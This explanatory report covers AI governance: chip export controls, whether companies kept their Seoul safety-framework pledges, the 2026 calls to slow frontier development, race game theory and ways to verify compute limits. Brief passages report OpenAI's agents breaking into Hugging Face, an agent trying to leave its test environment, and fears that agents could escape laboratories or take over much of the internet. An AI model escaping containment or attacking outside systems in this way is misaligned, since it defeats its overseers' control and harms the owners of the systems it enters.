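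It is still uncertain whether the controls work. Chinese models have come close to the American frontier despite four years of restrictions, which suggests the controls have failed. However, Indian Defense News reports that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, described the November rule as the first good-faith effort in a year and a half to close the loopholes. If he is right, nobody has yet tested properly enforced controls. The next two years should provide better evidence. The case for controls will be much stronger if Chinese developers fall behind once they can no longer rent chips abroad, but if they keep pace, Washington will have lost a good deal of trust for little benefit.

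### Why they disagree

Governments disagree about which risks come first, and the disagreement is mostly about facts. Kratsios has called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, and nobody can yet say how likely people are to lose control of an AI system permanently. Good evidence would be an alarming test result that institutes in several countries could repeat, or a full public investigation of an AI system's escape. If Lu is right about China, governments pay most attention to this danger when their own models could cause it, so a Chinese test of a Chinese model would probably influence Beijing more than an American warning. Such evidence would have less influence on a government whose main fear is that its country will have no AI at all.

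Governments disagree about whether AI rules should be binding, partly because they disagree about how much regulation slows developers down. The EU began enforcing its rules for frontier models in August 2026, so researchers can now compare when new models reach Europe and the United States, and how many serious incidents follow. Governments also differ in their values and in what they stand to gain. Kratsios fears central government control over AI more than he fears companies operating without it, while many Europeans fear the companies more. Most of the companies that would have to obey are American, which makes binding rules easier for Europe to support.

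**Which countries should take part.** Facts matter least in this dispute. Many governments sincerely believe in equality between states, but each of the powers also prefers the forum that suits it. China can expect wide support among the UN's 193 members, while the United States has more influence when it deals with one country at a time. Drafting records could be used to check the American claim that Chinese companies have shaped technical standards, but proof either way would be unlikely to persuade the United States to accept decisions by majority vote. A serious incident in a country outside the smaller groups might do more, because governments would see who had received no warning.

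Governments' positions on sharing chips and models depend mainly on advantage, and change as the advantage does. Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict access to some of its open models, either because they are dangerous or because foreigners could learn too much from them. Schaefer adds that the cost of training may push Chinese companies to stop giving their best models away. If China did withhold models, its complaints about American controls would be harder to defend, though the two governments might understand each other better. Both governments could decide which models to withhold more easily if independent tests measured how much an open model adds to what a criminal can already do.

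### Testing at home

The powers act more alike at home than their speeches suggest. Kratsios dismisses "speculative risks", but the action plan he helped write says that the most powerful systems may soon pose new dangers involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It directs CAISI, the renamed American institute, to test for these dangers with developers. It also says that federally funded research institutions should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and that this rule should be enforced rather than left to promises.

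Since 2023, China has required companies to assess the security of many public chatbots and register them with the authorities before launch. These checks focus on political and illegal content, and Lu describes the demands on the underlying models as modest. But the rules are expanding. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that the industry ministry and nine other central bodies drafted measures on the ethics of AI in August 2025. Schaefer expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

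A developer in California, Hangzhou, Paris or London can expect a powerful model to be examined before its release, whether by the company itself, a government institute or a censor. Only the Chinese and European authorities have regular legal powers over the result. The most promising overlap is in narrow questions, such as whether a model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. All of these governments would want to know that, and they could compare their tests for it without changing their views on free speech or world government.

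Beijing has reason to be wary even of this. Under the action plan, CAISI must also search Chinese models for hidden backdoors and assess foreign competitors' progress. An American tester who asks a Chinese colleague how a model did on a chemistry test may want to know about its safety or about a rival's capabilities, and the answer would help with both.

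## Have the promises been kept?

Governments have kept most of the AI promises that researchers have scored, partly because many of those promises were easy to keep. Companies have done worse on the more demanding Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Twenty companies eventually signed, but only twelve had published a safety framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Reviewers found most of the frameworks vague, and nobody has shown that any of the government or company promises made AI safer.

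### How researchers score governments

After each G7 summit, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto picks some of the leaders' commitments and checks whether each member has kept them. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 if it did nothing or acted against the commitment. The group picked 20 commitments from the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, and followed them from June 2024 to May 2025.

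One of the 20 promises was to work to ensure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) gives the EU and six countries +1 and France 0. The average is 7 ÷ 8, or about +0.88. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts this to a percentage, 94 per cent.

That figure does not mean that the G7 finished 94 per cent of the work. On this scale, a promise that all eight members had started on but none had completed would score 50 per cent, as would one that four members kept and four acted against.

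Recent scores are high. *G7 France*, which uses the group's data, gives 97 per cent for digital commitments from 2023, a category that includes AI, and 94 per cent for those from 2024. Six commitments from 2025 averaged 83 per cent by that December, six months after the summit. The book puts the long-run average at 74 per cent for digital subjects and 78 per cent for all G7 commitments. The digital average may be unreliable, because it is hard to reconcile with the book's lowest score for any year, 72 per cent.

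The scores also cover few of the promises. G7 leaders made 70 technology commitments in 2025, about two thirds of them on AI, according to *G7 France*. The group assessed six of the 70, which it chose as priorities, not at random.

### Why vague promises score well

At Biarritz in 2019, G7 leaders promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI". The G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) gave every member 100 per cent on this promise. It is hard to see how a government could have failed, since paying for a study or sending an official to a conference is a way of exploring.

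In 2023 the G20 promised to promote international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gave full marks to all 20 members it assessed, including the United States, China and Russia. Members could keep this promise without agreeing on what the discussions should lead to.

Suppose instead that each G7 government had promised to test, before release, whether each frontier model made in its country could help with biological weapons, and to publish the date of each test. Anyone could list the models and look for missing dates. A government that tested seven of nine models would get a 0 for partial compliance, although it had done far more than one that got +1 for exploring. High scores can therefore reflect modest promises, and a rise from one year to the next may only mean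 that the promises were worded more loosely.

A few promises from the AI summits were specific enough to check without a rating scale. Governments at Bletchley Park commissioned a shared scientific report, which has now appeared twice. Leaders in Seoul wanted a network of safety institutes, which formed six months later. Ministers planned to agree on risk thresholds but missed their deadline. Those thresholds might have required governments to restrict developers, which the report and the network did not.

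### Which companies published a framework

The companies' promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because outsiders can look for the document. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four joined later. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven with a framework, although xAI's was a draft. Seven had none. METR listed IBM and Samsung separately because their documents were related but did not fully meet its description of a framework. IBM's summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's covered AI that runs on its devices.

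METR (2025) counted a twelfth framework before the end of March, and its list from December 2025 still had twelve. The six companies without a public framework were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral and Zhipu still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

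All three Chinese signatories are among the six. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, which requires it to give officials a framework, so it may have one that the public cannot see. But in Seoul it promised to publish one.

### What reviewers found in the frameworks

The most detailed review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), comes from SaferAI, a research non-profit. It scored the twelve documents from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies lost marks for phrases such as "may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. A company that copied the best passage on each subject from its competitors would have scored 54 per cent.

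The frameworks were strongest on who decides whether to release a model and on what basis, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 per cent. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could check. The companies tended to write of "severe" or "acceptable" risk without defining either term. In Seoul the same companies had accepted that it should be possible to tell whether a model had breached a threshold, so most of them fell short of their own promise on this point.

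Some frameworks became vaguer in revision. Google DeepMind's framework included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". xAI said in its draft that it would notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies, but in its final version that it "may" do so.

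A low score from Stelling and colleagues does not prove that a company broke its promises, because their criteria are stricter than the Seoul text. They also judged only documents, so a company with careful staff and a short framework would score badly. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

For the *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and the companies' answers to the institute's survey. Anthropic's C+ was the best overall grade, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The overall grades are a poor measure of whether companies kept the Seoul promises, since two of the nine never signed and one indicator is whether a company answered the survey. The separate grades for safety frameworks are more relevant.

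| Signatory | Public framework, December 2025 | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade from the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | Yes | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D |
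| Nvidia | Yes | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | Yes | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | Yes | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Yes | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu AI | No | None | D− |
| Mistral AI | No | None | F |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | No | None | Not graded |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents only | None | Not graded |

Zhipu got a D− without a framework because the reviewers took account of the Chinese regulations it works under.

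Companies' own accounts of their conduct need checking too. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", a description that came from the company. Reviewers the following summer found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document reporting a model's test results and limits, although the company had promised in its draft framework to share such results.

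### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it better than its rivals. Two weeks later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that the model card was missing. Google took more than a month to publish detailed information on its safety tests, according to TIME. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, 2025). The campaign group PauseAI published the letter.

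Google DeepMind told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". The British government had already been asked in Parliament whether Google had complied. The minister Feryal Clark replied in a written answer, *Google* (2025), that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that its AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with developers.

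The Seoul text supports Google's position more than the company's critics acknowledged. Companies promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The G7's code of conduct is closer to what the lawmakers had in mind because it calls for a report on every significant new release, but it doesn't set a deadline either.

The lawmakers also objected that Google had not said whether the British institute tested the model. Google later said it had shared the model with the institute only after release. Under the Seoul text, companies take outside tests into account "as appropriate", so this was not a clear breach.

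Even so, a hospital choosing a model in early April needed the test results then. Google can reasonably claim to have kept the letter of its promise, but for those weeks nobody outside the company had the information the promise was meant to provide.

### Anthropic and the pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy contains recommendations for the whole industry, a "roadmap" for safety work, and risk reports with provision for outside review.

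An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument is that a company that stops alone falls behind, and a less careful rival builds the dangerous model anyway. A board member also preferred flexible responses to a rule that bound the company in advance.

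The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now think all AI companies' safety promises are worthless. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalls Anthropic employees telling him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. But the old pledge was weaker than he had understood. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage in the May 2025 version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

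Anthropic could either keep or break its Seoul commitment under the new policy. In Seoul, it promised not to develop or deploy a model that crosses a danger threshold the company has set if the model's safeguards fail, with no exception for what competitors do. The new policy no longer contains a promise to stop even if rivals continue. If Anthropic went ahead with such a model when a rival was about to release something similar, it would break the Seoul commitment.

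Changing the policy was not in itself a breach, because signatories may revise their approach if they explain the change publicly. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its change at length, unlike Google DeepMind and xAI.

Anthropic could also stay within the wording by redefining the threshold to count only the danger a model adds to what rival models already pose. Google DeepMind and Meta already measure risk partly in this way. But each company's standard then depends on the others', so they could all release more dangerous models without any of them crossing a threshold.

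The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing, but only if leading developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms they can all verify.

### What the Hiroshima answers contain

Developers that answer the G7's questionnaire describe their own practices, so its value depends on how much they say. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025, gathered 110 survey responses from researchers, companies, officials and campaigners, and interviewed some of the people who designed or used the questionnaire.

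They found most answers too general to verify. Few organisations distinguished between what they already did and what they planned to do. Many described red-teaming but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether it worked. The answers were general partly because many questions had the form "Does your organization do X?", so a company could answer that it had a privacy policy without explaining how it kept personal details out of its training data.

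The reports were also hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and about a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which a company can change later. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models.

An earlier OECD study by Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) covered 20 submissions and summarised what organisations said they did. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD has since revised the questionnaire to attract a wider range of organisations, but more participants would not make the answers easier to check. Bogen and colleagues wanted some standard questions answered with figures, examples of good answers, and a note of which parts an independent auditor had reviewed. But companies may resist being compared. In interviews at the University of Tokyo, participants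 objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports.

### Did the promises change anything?

The fact that a company kept a promise does not show that the promise changed its behaviour, or that any change made people safer. Researchers have good evidence on whether companies kept promises that outsiders can check, such as publishing a document, but know much less about promises on internal conduct. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful.

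There is some evidence that the Seoul text caused companies to act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so the text did not prompt those. Nine more companies published theirs in the ten months after it, which suggests that the deadline prompted at least some of them. But these nine also knew that the EU was preparing rules for frontier models, and eight other signatories had the same deadline and did not produce a full framework.

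The promises may have had more influence through legislation. GovAI says the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic's framework came before the Seoul summit, so some of that influence should be credited to the companies that acted first.

Organisations that answered the Hiroshima questionnaire reported internal benefits, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Bogen and colleagues also found that answering it could help a company clarify who was responsible for what and notice gaps in its policies. These benefits are plausible, but the evidence comes from volunteers, and neither account compares them with similar companies that did not take part. The G7 compliance scores cannot show whether summit commitments changed what governments did, because a government can get +1 for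 a programme it would have run anyway.

The available evidence cannot show whether risk has fallen. The Future of Life Institute describes a sharp rise in harm in the first half of 2026, including more lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots. It also reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. But models became more capable over the same period, and the danger might have grown faster without the promises. To separate the effect of the promises from that of growing capability, researchers would need records of near misses, such as the times a developer caught an agent trying to leave its test environment. Developers hold most of those records, and neither the Seoul commitments nor the G7 questionnaire requires them to share any.

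## Could governments agree on limits and check them?

Governments could already check a simple limit on AI, such as a cap on the number of chips in a known data centre, if they let inspectors in. Checking what the chips are computing without giving away secrets is much harder, and many of the tools for it are still unproven. Researchers, campaigners and company heads have proposed limits ranging from a short list of forbidden uses to a complete halt. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to any limit on how fast its own companies advance.

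### From red lines to a halt

A *red line* is a use or behaviour of AI that governments would forbid everywhere, whatever its benefits. For example, a red line might forbid developers to release a system that can copy itself onto other people's computers. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures have signed the call, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, according to the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Less than a month before the deadline, no such agreement exists. The closest is the American and Chinese promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

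In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new body would inspect any AI project above a certain size, require audits and restrict releases. The IAEA has less power. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone.

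Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further that October and proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. Member countries would build the most advanced AI together in one secure facility and forbid anyone else to build it. This would end the race, but much would depend on who controlled the facility. Governments could more easily accept a joint centre for safety research, like the physics laboratory CERN, because they could join without closing their own projects, but for the same reason it would not slow those projects down.

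Failed tests could also trigger a slowdown. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause the related work, and that other developers should be told and pause too. They would resume once they had adequate safeguards. A company would lose less by admitting a failed test if its rivals also had to stop, though it might still prefer not to run the test.

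The most far-reaching proposal is to halt work on superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on its development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, soon counted more than 50,000 signatures on the statement.

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another American non-profit, published a draft agreement the following month. It would ban some research and any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. People could keep using today's models. Scher's team acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

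### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of the leading American developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They were worried about AI systems doing more and more of the research needed to build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). At that point 1,224 people had signed. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably made it easier for so many employees of competing companies to sign.

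Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. The head of Anthropic wrote that developers must now slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, might take over much of the internet. An extra year or two, he argued, would let researchers greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are advanced enough to learn from. He proposed three steps:

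1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government help, since competition law may forbid rivals to agree on how fast they will work.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

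Amodei's third step would begin with tests before release and a ban on AI help with biological weapons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He might later add a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He considered a full pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify. He also wanted tighter controls on chips for China, arguing that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate.

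Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also supported the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This would protect the public from misuse, but a company's agents could still escape from its laboratory.

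Governments were less welcoming. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei had asked for a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay, which gave Beijing some reason to read the plan that way.

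Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company gains if all companies must keep their current positions. This is a reason for someone else to set the limit, but it does not show that the danger is invented.

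In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) suggested that American legislation include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try 14 days on its own. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

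Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14 days, if applied throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. These estimates are very uncertain. They come from the model used by Lifland's research group, the AI Futures Project, which has published its own plan for an international slowdown. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, because he thinks safety will take many years to solve and the American lead is much shorter than that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little does not help and the driver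 has to stop.

### When would a country hold back?

Much of this disagreement is about what each country would do if the other stopped. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, offers two simple models. The table shows how country A ranks the four possible outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Country B ranks them the same way from its own side.

| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
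|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A holds back, B races | 1 | 1 |

In a trust dilemma, both countries like mutual restraint best. Even winning a race is worse for A, because A might lose control of what it builds. But A's worst outcome is to hold back while B races, so A should do whatever it expects B to do. If the numbers measure how much A values each outcome, A should hold back when it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Verification may be all the two countries need, since it can give each that confidence.

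In a prisoner's dilemma between two governments, A and B, A does better by racing whatever B does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and score 2, though both would have preferred to hold back and score 3. Inspections alone do not help here, because if inspectors reported that B had stopped, A would only learn that it could win by racing.

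Inspections do help if B can respond to what they find. Suppose that when B catches A cheating, it resumes the race in time to catch up, so A gets 2 instead of 4. If B has a 60 per cent chance of catching A, cheating is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 to A, less than the 3 it gets by keeping the agreement. With these numbers, any chance of detection above 50 per cent is enough to make cheating worse for A than complying. Inspectors can therefore miss some cheating, as long as what they do find comes early enough for B to catch up.

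Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the second model to companies, none of which can risk slowing down alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, applies the first to countries. It argues that a government has a strong reason to race only if it believes superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, but that if this is true, racing is also extremely dangerous. A rival might attack the leader's data centres before it won, or steal the technology and keep pace. The system would also be powerful enough to overwhelm the state that built it, and the few people who controlled it could seize power at home.

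The argument is convincing for a government that accepts that all these dangers are real. But a government that believes in the military advantage and thinks it will manage the other dangers is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled an AI race as a game whose structure depends on what governments believe. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If a government thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, its expected loss from racing is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 times the value of winning. If both governments thought this, each would pause even if the other did not, so they would have little need for inspectors.

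When countries fear catastrophe less, the model produces a trust dilemma, a race, or a situation in which the leading country pauses and the one behind tries to overtake it. Racing is most tempting when the two countries are nearly level. A pause becomes more likely if the winner's advantage is smaller or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. The study has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban. Still, it shows why the speeches matter, because leaders who say that the winner takes everything are describing the conditions in which an agreement is hardest to reach, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out.

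### Four ways to check

If the United States and China agreed not to train any model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, each country would want several ways to check the other's compliance, because every method has gaps.

**Counting chips.** A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, and few factories can make them. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the factory, follow it to a registered data centre and make surprise visits to check that it is still there. They would have to visit Chinese factories as well as the Taiwanese ones that make most American-designed chips. Smuggled chips and those already in use would be harder to trace. Present records are so poor that the think tank CNAS could only estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024.

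Governments could look for large AI data centres by their power use. With cooling and other equipment, a chip such as Nvidia's H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 of them draws around 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes, and satellites can see the cooling plant and the power lines. A site with 10,000 chips draws only 14 megawatts and could be mistaken for a factory. It is also hard to tell from electricity use what the chips are doing. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training its own successor looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes. A meter close to the chips could reveal more, because the power use of thousands of chips tends to rise and fall together during a training run, but operators can smooth out these swings.

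During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model. To check the developer's records, an inspector could take one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and see whether the result matches the next copy. If the records covered 1,000 stretches and the developer had falsified 100 of them, an inspector who repeated 20 at random would find at least one false stretch about 88 per cent of the time, after redoing only 2 per cent of the work. The match will rarely be exact because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so the two sides would have to agree on how much difference to allow.

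The inspector also has to ask what the chips were doing when they were not producing these records. If the declared work explains only 60 per cent of what a data centre could have computed that month, the operator should account for the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this "compute accounting" and discusses how to handle cases where a system performs the same operations more than once, since an operator could otherwise declare one piece of work twice to hide secret work.

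**Protecting whistleblowers.** A secret project needs engineers, and any of them might report it. If 200 people each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would report it that year is 87 per cent. The true figure could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. A treaty could let inspectors interview staff in private and offer informants money and a safe place to live abroad. People would be hardest to protect in the countries where their information mattered most.

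### How long a limit lasts

An H100 chip can perform at most about 1,000 trillion operations a second. In training it often waits for data, so this estimate assumes 40 per cent of that speed, or 400 trillion operations a second. Together, 10,000 chips would perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and take 289 days to reach a total of 10<sup>26</sup>. With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days.

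Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing a language model needs to reach a given standard had been halving about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain in efficiency each year. The table shows what happens if that continues.

| Years after the limit begins | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
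|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 289 days | 29 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 96 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 32 days | 3 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 11 days | 1 day |

After three years, a developer could stay under the limit and still build a model that would originally have taken 27 times as many operations as the treaty allowed. Governments could lower the limit by two thirds every year, but it would then cover more universities and small companies each time. Inspectors would also have less time to find a secret site. If they visit every six months, they have a fair chance of interrupting a run of 289 days but very little chance of interrupting one of 11 days.

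This is why the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would also ban some research. But inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can tell whether a researcher has had a useful idea. A limit on computing power is therefore more useful for delaying a dangerous ability by a few years than for preventing it permanently.

### What works now and what does not

Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal verification methods were not yet technically feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace them. Governments can already visit sites, compare sales records, study satellite pictures and interview staff. They lack a way to check the computing itself without revealing other information.

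*Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies six largely separate ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Because these methods are separate, a country would have to defeat several at once to cheat undetected. However, engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology. Each side would also worry that the other had hidden a backdoor in the monitoring equipment, so both would need a way to inspect large numbers of devices.

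How much of this technology is necessary depends on politics. If the United States and China trusted each other enough to open their data centres, they could begin with in-person inspections and electricity meters. The less access they allow, the more they depend on devices that still need years of development.

IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build up the technical skills together. The two governments could test the verification equipment on a few hundred older chips in a neutral country, running a model that is already public. They would reveal nothing valuable and would learn which methods work.

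### A test ban and a hidden bomb programme

Countries could check compliance with one nuclear weapons agreement from a distance, but a country evaded another even while inspectors were there.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Each country could detect the banned tests from outside the others' territory. The ban held and greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it didn't stop the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and went on to explode more bombs there than they had in the open air.

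Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the IAEA regularly inspected only the nuclear material that Iraq declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting for years. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but it applies only in countries that accept it.

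Most of the evidence of AI training is inside a building, as it was with Iraq's nuclear programme, so training is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Inspectors who could visit only registered data centres would repeat the IAEA's mistake in Iraq. They would need the right to ask about any large, unexplained use of electricity and to inspect the site.

The test ban is still a useful guide to what governments should limit first. Amodei compares his speed limit to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, which capped missiles. The New Indian Express objects that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement the way satellites could count missiles. Amodei's waiting period would be easier to check, because an evaluator inside the company could see when staff first used a new model for research. Even so, one country would have to let in the other's evaluators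 or trust a neutral party.

### Secrets, power and lost cures

An inspector with enough access to catch cheating could probably also steal secrets. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators at American companies are already being denied the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If Anthropic and OpenAI hesitate to show everything to evaluators they invited, they will be even more reluctant to admit Chinese officials. Inspectors could repeat the training inside a sealed room that releases only a "pass" or "fail" result, but both sides would have to trust the room. Secrecy is already imperfect, though. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that even the wartime project to build the atomic bomb leaked important information to the Soviet Union.

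Limits could also put too much power in a few hands. An agency that can see what every large computer is doing could be used against dissidents, and a single world laboratory would give great power to anyone who captured it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that its methods need safeguards against such abuse. But a race could also concentrate power, because it may leave one company or government with an overwhelming advantage. An inspectorate that can only count chips and report violations would have much less power than such a company or government, which is an argument for limiting it to those tasks.

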